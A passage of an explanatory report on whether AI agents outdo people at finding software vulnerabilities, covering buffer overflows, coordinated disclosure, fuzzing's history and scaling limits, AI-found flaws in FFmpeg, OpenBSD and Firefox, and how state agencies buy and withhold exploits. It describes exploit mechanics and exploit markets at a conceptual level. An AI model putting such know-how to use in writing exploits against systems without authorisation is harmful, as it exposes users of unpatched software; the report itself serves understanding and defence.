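# Whether AI surpasses people at finding software vulnerabilities, and what that means for security

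## What is a software vulnerability, and how is one found, reported and fixed?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner forbids, such as reveal private data, run a stranger's commands or shut down. Most large programs have some. For decades, specialists looked for them by eye or with tools that needed an expert to set them up and sort through the output. Since 2024, AI agents have done this work too. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that plans steps, runs tools and acts on the results. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, found that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. People still dispute whether agents now outdo the best human specialists, and whether the makers and users of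 software will be able to keep up with the flaws that agents find.

### A message that is too long

A program that receives messages might set aside 20 places in memory for each one, one place per character, and copy in whatever arrives without checking the length. A 12-character message fits, but the last four characters of a 24-character message overwrite whatever is stored next in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives nearly the same example, with a surname in place of the message.

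The missing check is a bug, which is any mistake in a program. Whether it is also a vulnerability depends on who can reach it. If only the owner types the messages, on their own machine, a crash caused by an overlong one is a nuisance. If the program takes messages from the internet, a stranger can crash it at will, or do worse. The CVE Program, the international body that catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, makes the same distinction in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), under which a fault with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability.

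An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, in this case a particular message. Programs of this kind often use memory near the 20 places to store the address of the next instruction to run after the copying. An attacker can choose the surplus characters so that they replace that address with another, and the program then runs code the attacker chose.

Modern systems make this harder. Many of them shuffle the layout of memory, so the attacker does not know which address to write, and block code from running in regions meant for data. MITRE calls neither defence complete, partly because attackers often use a second flaw that reveals the layout. Serious exploits therefore tend to link several vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, wrote a web browser exploit that linked four, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos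 Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and a person or a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

The toy program can be fixed with a line or two of code that compares the input's length with 20 and rejects anything longer. Some programming languages do this check automatically. Because the fix is so well known, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) call buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*. They acknowledge in the same alert that these defects are still common and regularly lead to break-ins.

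Many vulnerabilities don't involve memory. For example, a website may insert a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can make the database run it.

### From mistake to installed fix

A mistake in code can go undiscovered for many years. In 2003 the programmers of FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for nearly every major service, added a table recording which slice of a picture each small block belongs to. The table could hold numbers up to 65,535, and 65,535 meant that a block was not yet assigned to a slice, but the code didn't limit the number of slices. Real videos use only a handful per frame, so the bug was harmless. It became a vulnerability in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code. After that, a frame with 65,536 slices would make the decoder treat empty space as a neighbouring block and write outside its own memory. Mythos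 Preview found the flaw in 2026. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily build an exploit on it, so it may never have been exploited in its sixteen years as a vulnerability.

Before AI agents, there were three main ways to find vulnerabilities. The oldest is to read the code and reason about what it would do with hostile input. Mozilla says in *Firefox: The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that elite researchers find vulnerabilities this way that tools miss, but that the work is slow and the experts are scarce. Researchers also have to learn obscure subjects. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), Thomas and Erin Ptacek recall top exploit developers studying how browsers draw fonts, only because font code handles a lot of data from untrusted sources.

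Static analysis tools automate part of code review by flagging suspicious patterns without running the code. Fuzzing tools run the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and detect crashes. Both produce long lists of possible vulnerabilities, many of which are false alarms or bugs that don't matter.

No method is guaranteed to find every vulnerability. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) attributes this limit to a theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether some path through it ends in a state that an attacker can use. People can prove that particular programs are safe in particular respects, but for most software, a search that finds no vulnerabilities does not prove that there are none.

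Next, someone has to confirm the candidate, ideally with a proof that others can run. For the toy program, an overlong message that crashes it would be enough. The share of reported findings that prove to be real vulnerabilities is called precision. If a finder sends ten reports and the maker accepts nine, precision is 90%. Low precision wastes the time of whoever receives the reports, since a false report can take as long to read as a true one.

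A well-meaning finder then tells the software's maker privately. Until the maker knows about the flaw, no fix exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which attacks using zero-days lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. Criminals don't report the flaws they find, and intelligence agencies have long kept some of theirs secret.

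Those who do report a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they give the maker a fixed time, often 90 days, to release a fix before they publish the details. Google Project Zero, a well-known team of researchers, sets out its rules in its *90+30 policy*. If the maker releases a fix on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77, which gives users 30 days to update. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes the details anyway, though makers who are nearly done can get a short grace period. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90. Since 2025 the team has also announced each report within about a week of making it, naming the maker and the product but leaving out anything that would help an attacker. For example, its public tracker lists a report made to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

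All this assumes, as Lbath and colleagues spell out, that discoveries are rare, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw while the maker works on a fix. If searching becomes easy for everyone, 90 days of secrecy will give much less protection.

When the flaw becomes public, it normally gets a CVE record, a uniquely numbered entry in the CVE Program's list. Software makers, open-source projects, research teams and national response centres issue these records. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records published between January and October 2025, and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. These totals are an imperfect measure of how many vulnerabilities exist, because issuers use judgement about whether two related faults are one vulnerability or two, and the list cannot include a flaw that someone is keeping secret.

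Records often carry a severity rating of low, medium, high or critical. The rating usually comes from a score out of ten that combines how easily an attacker could use the flaw with how much damage would follow. Ratings are estimates, and finders tend to overstate severity. In 2026 Anthropic reported that experts, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The experts judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) to be real and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical, so they rated close to a third of the real flaws lower than the model had.

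The maker's fix, or patch, has to remove the cause of the vulnerability. CSET warns against patching the exploit instead. In the toy program, that would mean blocking the one message an attacker was seen to send, while still letting through every other message of more than 20 characters. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

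A released fix protects a device only once it is installed. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, explains that when a chip maker fixes its driver, the phone manufacturer has to build the fix into its own software before the phone's owner can install it. In businesses, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

During that time the flaw is called an n-day. It is public, and the maker has usually fixed it, but systems that haven't been updated are still vulnerable. N-days are easier to exploit than zero-days in one respect, because an attacker can compare the old code with the patched code to find the mistake.

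### Two forecasts

The trouble automated discovery will cause depends on how fast flaws are found compared with how fast fixes are installed. Suppose researchers report 100 vulnerabilities in a product, spread evenly over a year, and each takes 90 days to fix. About 25 are unfixed at any one time. If researchers report the same 100 in a single week, all of them are unfixed at once. If an attacker finds them and tells no one, the 90-day repair period doesn't begin.

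In the gradual forecast, AI finds flaws no faster than defenders can handle them, and software ends up safer. Carlini and colleagues argue for this by analogy with fuzzing. When engineers first ran fuzzers at large scale, others worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to go the same way, with software makers using them to catch flaws before shipping new code. They work for the company that built the model, but they also warn that the transition may be "tumultuous" and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

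The catastrophic forecast is that AI will become so good at finding vulnerabilities that whoever has it can break most software at once. Much of the reasoning comes from the Ptaceks, who predicted in March 2026 that progress "won't be a slow burn, but rather a step function". They argue that few people can write a good exploit, and those people have focused on valuable targets such as browsers and phones. Routers, printers and hospital systems have stayed fairly safe because they didn't get that skilled attention. With AI agents, attackers no longer need to ration it, so they can target everything. Browsers and phones update themselves, but someone has to go to the site to update much of the rest.

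The Ptaceks don't fully endorse the catastrophic forecast. They expect these abilities to spread widely, including to models that anyone can download, whereas the worst case requires one party to be well ahead of everyone else, or defenders to be too slow to use what they have. They also report a colleague's objection that layered defences will keep vulnerabilities hard to exploit even after they become easy to find. The gradual forecast could hold for a browser that updates itself overnight, while the catastrophic one holds for a hospital device that no one has updated in years.

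### What "better than people" can mean

The claim that AI surpasses people at finding vulnerabilities can mean several things, and a system can surpass people in one sense but not in another.

The simplest way for AI to surpass people is to find more vulnerabilities. Counts are easy to publish, but they grow with the money spent on searching, and a thousand shallow flaws count for more than one that lets an attacker into every phone.

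AI could also surpass people by finding vulnerabilities more cheaply, but whether it does depends on which costs are counted. The run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $50. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues give both figures and say that the smaller one makes sense only with hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Neither figure seems to include the wages of the experts who check the reports.

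Higher precision is a third possible meaning. Lbath and colleagues measure precision because someone can check every flaw that a system reports, while nobody knows how many it missed. But a researcher can reach 100% precision by being overly cautious and reporting only one flaw they are sure of each year.

How quickly an exploit can be written matters most in relation to how long a fix takes to arrive. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit by morning. A defender who needs six months to update is at serious risk when exploits can be written that quickly, even if a good specialist could have written the same one in a few weeks.

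The strongest claim, that AI finds flaws no human would find, is very hard to establish. People and fuzzers missed the FFmpeg flaw for sixteen years, but that doesn't show they could not have found it. Mozilla wrote that it had seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot. That puts the model level with the best people in the kinds of flaws it can find, but doesn't show that it can find kinds they cannot. The difference may not matter much for security. CSET observes that most new vulnerabilities are variants of familiar patterns, so an attacker who could find enough ordinary flaws quickly and cheaply would not need exotic ones.

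## Why did fuzzing bring flaws to light gradually?

The forecast of gradual discovery is based on the precedent of fuzzing, which has uncovered tens of thousands of bugs, but over many years. It took that long because of how fuzzers work and how much people have to do before a fuzzer can start.

### How a fuzzer finds a flaw

Slides from EPFL, a Swiss university, show the simplest kind of fuzzer, a blind one, in a few lines of code: an endless loop generates random characters, runs the program on them and saves any input that makes it fail. Barton Miller and colleagues introduced the technique in 1990. *Raise or Check* (2026) reports that random input crashed more than 24% of the 88 programs they tried.

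Blind fuzzing is bad at finding a flaw that an input can reach only by passing a check. Suppose the toy message program measures the length of every message except those that begin with CMD. If each character can take 256 values, a random message begins with CMD about once in 16.8 million tries.

A coverage-guided fuzzer finds the right input in stages. The user supplies ordinary inputs, called seeds, such as "see you at noon". The fuzzer picks one, mutates it, perhaps by changing a character or by deleting or repeating a stretch of text, and runs the program on the result. A special compiler has placed a marker at each branch in the program, so the fuzzer can record which code ran. Most mutated messages run the same code as the seed, and the fuzzer discards them. But if the program checks for the prefix CMD one letter at a time, a message that begins with C gets one check further than any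 before it. The fuzzer keeps that message and mutates it until it has one that begins with CM, then does the same to reach CMD. Each letter takes about 256 tries at the right position, so the whole prefix takes fewer than 800.

Eventually a mutation makes the rest of the message longer than 20 characters, and the program writes outside its memory. That may not cause a crash, since the overwritten memory might not be in use. Developers therefore build the program with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and stops the program as soon as it touches one. The fuzzer saves the input that triggered the error, and anyone can run it again to confirm the bug. Carlini and colleagues use the same checker to confirm the bugs AI models find.

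### From one programmer's tool to a public service

Michał Zalewski released AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) in 2013. A University of Bern researcher (2020) described it as the first practical high-performance guided fuzzer. Google's libFuzzer works similarly but tests individual functions, whereas AFL runs the whole program.

Coverage feedback doesn't help with every check. If a program compares four letters in a single step, an input with only two correct letters runs no new code, so a fuzzer may need about 4.3 billion tries. Another technique, symbolic execution, treats the input as a set of unknowns and uses a solver to calculate values that pass the check. It is precise, but too slow to cover a large program by itself.

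Teams combined such methods in the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, an early attempt by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fully automate finding, proving and patching vulnerabilities. Some people in the field thought a revolution was under way. A security engineer wrote in Trail of Bits' *The Smart Fuzzer Revolution* (2017) that automated testing had advanced more in the last two years than in the ten before, citing AFL, libFuzzer and the Challenge.

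Ten years after the Challenge, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wrote in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) that existing approaches still needed human knowledge and intervention throughout. By then DARPA had held a second contest, this time with language models. By its finals in August 2025, the competing systems had found 18 zero-days in open-source software that was in real use.

Fuzzing had a larger effect through OSS-Fuzz, a service Google launched in December 2016 that fuzzes important open-source projects on Google's machines for free. A project's developers upload instructions for building their software, along with the code that connects it to the fuzzer. OSS-Fuzz fetches the current version and fuzzes it, typically for about ten minutes a day. When the software crashes, OSS-Fuzz automatically files a report and keeps it private for 90 days or until the developers fix the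 bug.

*OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported that after five months the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had helped find and fix over 8,900 vulnerabilities across 850 projects by February 2023. Google's latest published total, from May 2025, is over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. These totals work out at roughly 1,400 vulnerabilities a year up to early 2023 and 1,800 a year after that, so the world never had to deal with all of the flaws at once.

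### Why the next flaw costs more than the last

Fuzzing is automatic, but having enough computers may not let someone find every flaw at once. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested how discovery grows with computing power. They ran libFuzzer and AFL on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Most runs lasted six hours, and they repeated each one between four and 20 times. They didn't have thousands of machines, so they simulated them. If one machine found a bug after 64 minutes, they assumed that 64 machines would find it after one minute.

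On that assumption, twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, and 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in almost six hours. But in a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, every doubling of the number of machines added a roughly constant number of discoveries. Continuing to find new flaws at a steady rate therefore requires exponentially more machines.

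Suppose 100 machine-days of fuzzing find 10 flaws in a product, and each doubling of the total effort finds 5 more. Then 200 machine-days find 15 flaws and 400 find 20. Reaching 60 flaws requires ten doublings, or 102,400 machine-days. The first ten flaws take 10 machine-days each, while the last five take 10,240 each. With 102,400 machines, the 60 flaws could be found in one day, but finding 65 in a day would require 204,800 machines.

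Fuzzing finds flaws gradually because some are much easier to hit than others. If a random input triggers a flaw with probability p, the chance that n inputs trigger it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest flaw, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. A thousand inputs then have a 63% chance of finding the easiest flaw, 39% for the next and 22% for the third. With two thousand inputs, the chances are 86%, 63% and 39%. Doubling the inputs gives each flaw after the first the same chance that the next easier one had before, so the expected total rises by about one flaw. Böhme and Falk got the same pattern when they simulated a thousand targets with widely varying odds. The pattern disappears if all flaws are equally easy to hit, or if only one is left.

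This gives an advantage to whoever has already searched thoroughly. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five more critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

Their law has exceptions. For three of the six programs they tested with AFL, increasing the number of machines exponentially produced less than a linear gain in one measure of progress. In libxml2, a library for reading structured text, coverage rose slowly and then suddenly sped up, even though the fuzzer hadn't changed. The vulnerability results also rest on only 25 known flaws. *UltraFuzz* (2020) raises another objection, reporting that well-coordinated fuzzers can speed up by a larger factor than the increase in machines. That would slow the growth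 in the number of machines needed for each new discovery, though it wouldn't necessarily stop it.

The law's most important limit is that it applies only to running more of the same fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for comments, the fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can cut the machine time needed to find it by orders of magnitude. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) reached a similar result with a mathematical model in which blind fuzzers stopped finding flaws after a few months, while more creative methods were slower at first but still found some after ten years. Different flaws are easy for a new method to find, and some of them would have taken the old method millions of machine-days.

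### What more machines cannot fix

Somebody has to write the code, called a harness, that passes the fuzzer's raw data to the part of the program under test in a form that part accepts. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, lists the work involved: reading the documentation, learning how to call the functions correctly, writing the test program, setting up the memory checker, and working out whether each crash is new. A large program may need many harnesses, and a badly written harness can cause crashes unrelated to the program.

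This labour greatly held back discovery. In *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019), automatically generated harnesses led to about twenty times as many bugs as a single handwritten one. Most of these bugs appeared soon after fuzzing began, so they were easy bugs that no one had pointed a fuzzer at.

A fuzzer's harness also determines which code it can reach. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) describes the encryption library mbedtls, whose code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer ran stayed almost the same. The paper also cites a study of stalled coverage that traced 61.7% of the obstacles to harness design.

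Even code that a fuzzer reaches may contain a flaw that appears only under particular settings or timing. Bajaj and colleagues describe a flaw in Linux that appeared only when two operations overlapped at a specific moment. Attempts that missed this overlap ran no new code, so the fuzzer got no feedback to guide it toward the flaw. The flaw lasted more than four years despite continuous fuzzing.

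Finally, a fuzzer needs a signal that something has gone wrong, and many flaws don't produce one. If a shop's website shows a customer somebody else's invoice, nothing crashes and no memory is damaged. The program runs as written, and only someone who knows what the shop intended would see a problem. Programmers can add checks for rules such as who may see an invoice, but they have to think of each rule first.

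Google began to remove the first of these obstacles before agents could search for flaws by themselves. In August 2023, its OSS-Fuzz team used a language model to write harnesses and fix those that failed to compile. By November 2024, the model was also running the harnesses, fixing its obvious mistakes and sorting through the crashes. Google reported that the new harnesses covered 370,000 more lines of code across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

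The fuzzers found 26 new vulnerabilities this way, in projects that had already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. Google thinks the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. Another was in cJSON, in a function that already had a human-written harness. SC Media reported that the model behind all 26 was code-bison, which is primitive by 2026 standards, and that most of the flaws let a program read memory it shouldn't.

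OSS-Fuzz had found 11,000 vulnerabilities by then, but more computing time with the old harnesses would not have found these 26. In 2026 FuzzingBrain, a bug-finding project, reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of which it found by auditing OSS-Fuzz's existing harnesses. Repairing broken harnesses exposed two more old bugs, including one that had been in OpenSSL for 25 years. CERT Polska now says that language models can do the routine work of a fuzzing campaign faster than people, and often better, if they follow a clear procedure.

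### A surge, then a plateau

Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects that had joined OSS-Fuzz. The first session found a bug in almost 36% of the projects. That share fell to 20% for the second session and below 5% by the 26th. It then stayed around 2.19%, drifting slightly downward, for more than two thousand sessions.

For a project fuzzed once a day, a rate of 2.19% means the fuzzer finds something on about eight days a year. The rate doesn't fall to zero partly because programmers keep making mistakes. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that recent changes to the code had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Their own figures count all bugs equally, including harmless ones, and cover prominent projects that probably had better testing than most. Vulnerabilities are rarer. When *Raise or Check* simulated several ways of allocating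 sessions, the most efficient needed about 92 sessions per vulnerability and the least efficient about 680.

So each project had its own surge, and the surges came at different times because projects joined OSS-Fuzz over years, as developers found the time to write harnesses. OSS-Fuzz had 47 projects in 2017, 850 in early 2023 and 1,320 by August 2025. These staggered starts are probably the main reason the overall total grew so evenly. If a thousand projects like those in the study had all joined on the same day, about 360 of them would have had a bug to deal with that day.

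People mean this plateau when they say that fuzzing led to a new equilibrium. Attackers used fuzzers too, but developers of well-run projects could fuzz each new version soon after writing it and remove the easy flaws before attackers found them. These counts don't measure how many break-ins fuzzing prevented, and the projects that never joined may have gained nothing.

### Is fuzzing the right precedent for AI?

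Carlini and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course, partly because they think defenders will eventually direct their resources more efficiently than attackers. After Anthropic's models found flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, Mozilla's engineers called the situation "analogous to the early days of fuzzing" in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* and predicted a large backlog of flaws that people can now discover. If the comparison holds, a flood of reports in 2026 would mark the beginning of an equilibrium.

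Past experience also suggests that no single tool will find every bug. A sceptic on Hacker News (2026), a programmers' forum, wrote, "Just like how fuzzers will find all the bugs, right?" The bug-finding company AISLE argues similarly in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that fuzzing never found all of OpenSSL's flaws, and that each improvement in AI will reveal more that couldn't be found before. AISLE sells bug-finding, so it has a reason to expect that flaws will keep turning up, but OpenSSL's record does support its argument.

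Agents also seem to run into diminishing returns, as fuzzers do. Carlini and colleagues start each agent on a different file, partly to keep the agents from finding the same bug hundreds of times. If repeated searches with one model mostly turn up the same flaws, a defender who searches first and fixes them will leave fewer for an attacker to find with that model.

Fuzzing slowed down because it required human labour and its coverage was limited, and AI may remove both limits. An agent can write its own harness, or read the code without one. Bajaj and colleagues describe a reversed comparison in the core of Apple's operating systems. It is obvious to anyone who reads the right line, but a fuzzer would have needed an elaborate harness to trigger it. Agents can also look for logic errors by comparing what code does with what its author seems to have intended. They can also work on neglected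 software, much of which has parts that "have never even seen a fuzzer", as *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* puts it.

Firefox is a good test of the reply because Mozilla had fuzzed it heavily for years, so it should have been on the plateau. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and only about 37 of the 382 that Mozilla found itself came from fuzzing and other older techniques. So a fuzzing plateau mostly shows that fuzzers have run out of easy flaws, and it is weak evidence of how many flaws are left for a different method.

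Fuzzing is therefore a better guide to the pattern of discovery in one program than to its timing. A single model applied to a single program may well produce a surge and then a plateau. But new models arrive every few months, and Mozilla says that replacing one with another is trivial once the surrounding system exists. Each replacement is more like inventing a better fuzzer than buying more machines, so Böhme and Falk's cost curve may start again from a lower point. The surges also don't have to be spread over a decade, because an agent can start on a program whose developers have never prepared it for testing.

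Finding and fixing flaws with AI still takes labour, though. Mozilla built its AI system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure and had to adapt the system to Firefox over many rounds. The system has to remove duplicates, rank the findings and track each fix, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Most of that work comes after discovery, and an attacker who wants a single usable flaw can skip it.

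## How do state agencies find exploits and keep them secret?

Intelligence agencies have long been attackers of that kind, and their record is the closest thing to a historical test of what happens when someone holds vulnerabilities that the makers don't know about. In *After the Flood*, Michael Daniel and Jason Healey (2026) describe the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days. They add that some flaws were so dangerous that hackers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, wanted to tell the makers.

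### What an agency gains, and who stays exposed

An agency can often use an n-day instead of a zero-day, for example when a foreign official's computer is missing last year's updates. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, think that many and perhaps most offensive operations use flaws that are already public. Agencies need zero-days for targets who install every update promptly. If an agency reports such a flaw to the software's maker, the maker fixes it, the target's computer installs the update, and the agency loses its access.

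But the official uses the same software as everyone else. Suppose an agency knows of a flaw in an email program with 100 million users and exploits it to spy on 50 of them. The rest stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret in a 2017 statement that Sauter reprinted in *Document* (2017). He argued that exploits help the government identify attackers and collect evidence against them, and that disclosing everything would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" because rival states and criminals would keep using exploits. He also thought American disclosures were unlikely to lead to fixes for the particular flaws that rivals were using. That last argument depends on how often two parties find the same flaw, which researchers have tried to measure.

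### Finding exploits and buying them

Agencies employ their own researchers, hire contractors and buy from brokers. Ablon and Bogart got a rare look at this trade through a private research group they call BUSBY. Governments use its exploits, and some of its staff had worked for governments. After finding a promising vulnerability, BUSBY took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, with a range of 1 to 955 days. The researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that finding the vulnerability generally took longer.

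The researchers often have to guess what to look for, because a customer may not want to reveal its target. One team said 99% of its exploits went to customers, while another said closer to 50%.

Prices are partly public because some brokers advertise. In 2016 the broker Zerodium offered up to $1.5 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. One research firm told RAND that its prices were three to five times Zerodium's list prices, as quoted in blkstone's *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017). The FBI reportedly paid about $1 million in 2016 for a technique to unlock a single iPhone, which many people suspect was a zero-day. By 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* gives a range of a few hundred thousand to several million dollars for browser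 exploits.

At such prices, even a rich agency can't buy an exploit for everything. Budget documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA had $25.1 million to buy vulnerabilities in 2013, enough for 25 exploits at $1 million each or 250 at $100,000. Ablon and Bogart found that labour accounts for less than half of an exploit's price, and most of the rest reflects how useful the exploit is and how few are for sale.

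Spyware companies also buy exploits, and they sell governments ready-made tools for breaking into phones. In 2025 they overtook states on Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*. One of them, NSO Group, reportedly kept several exploits in reserve so that it could switch to another whenever a maker fixed the one in use.

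### How the US government decides

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to review many of the flaws it finds. "Equities" means the competing interests of the agencies involved. The government set up the process in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014, when researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that exposed secrets held by a large share of the world's websites. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to support its claim that the government would have disclosed such a flaw.

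Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* gives the fullest account of how the U.S. government decides which vulnerabilities to disclose and which to keep secret. The process barely functioned until 2014. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says the NSA was internally reviewing the vulnerabilities it found, but they weren't reaching the White House.

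On paper, an agency that discovers a zero-day sends a secretariat a description of it and a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect them. If they can't agree, the review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, which use exploits, and the Department of Homeland Security, which defends civilian networks. The departments of State, Energy and Commerce also take part.

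If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to tell the maker. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the flaw every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a rival state are using it. The board can also choose an intermediate option, such as limiting how agencies may use the flaw or warning only selected organisations.

Daniel published the main criteria for keeping a flaw secret in 2014, and Ablon and Bogart reprint them. Officials ask how widely the software is used in important systems, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else exploited it. They also ask how badly they need the intelligence the flaw could provide, whether they could get it another way, and how likely anyone else is to find the flaw. These criteria might justify keeping secret a flaw in equipment sold mainly in a hostile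 country, but not one in Windows.

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts anyone can answer these questions reliably. She told Zetter that even Microsoft struggled to judge how much damage a flaw could do, because other companies had built its code into medical devices and bank machines without its knowledge.

The US government changed its process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws in 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of NSA hacking tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the new charter as a response to demands for openness after the leak. Under the charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), officials should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. A critic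 quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) objected that this was "policy not law", so any administration could change it. Congress has since required annual reports, but has not made the rest of the policy law.

Agencies don't have to submit a flaw for review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar understanding. They only have to tell the board's chair that it exists. Zetter points out that a seller wants such an agreement when it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers some of the flaws that other people are most likely to have already.

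Officials have said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. In early 2025, Zetter could find only one yearly total, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal 2023, including 29 that were new to the process and ten that the board had kept secret in an earlier year. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 the makers later fixed.

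If the 90% figure held for new flaws in 2023, the board reviewed about 32 of them and kept about three. That would be a small addition to the stock, but it leaves out every exempt flaw, and the percentage doesn't show whether those three were the most dangerous. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if other people rarely find the same flaws and flaws last for years, an honest board would seldom vote to give up anything from the NSA's stock. That makes the official figure look even odder. Perhaps agencies mostly submit flaws they have little use for.

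### Britain and China

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published an outline of its own process for deciding whether to disclose flaws in 2018. Like the American process, it favours disclosure by default and requires a review of each secret flaw at least once a year. But most of the decision-making stays inside GCHQ. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. If the panel favours secrecy or can't agree, the case goes to a GCHQ board. The hardest cases go to a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, provides the outside check. Britain also exempts some flaws from the process, including some that partner countries have already reviewed.

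Since September 2021, China has required companies that make software or network equipment sold there to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid researchers to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. American and British officials decide what to do with flaws that their own agencies have found or bought, whereas the Chinese state also receives reports of flaws that other people found, usually before a fix exists. If a maker releases a fix 90 days after learning of a flaw, the ministry will have known about the flaw for at least 88 days.

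The ministry has said that the rules are meant to get flaws fixed, and defenders could use early warning to do that. But Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reporting system in 2023 and found that the ministry shares reports with bodies that work with China's civilian intelligence service. Nobody has shown publicly how many reports have become exploits.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

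The case for keeping flaws secret is stronger if nobody else is likely to find them. RAND's study was the first to test how likely that is with data on real zero-days. BUSBY withheld 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share and gave Ablon and Bogart records of 207 others from 2002 to 2016. The researchers checked whether each underlying vulnerability was still secret and, if not, when and how it had become public.

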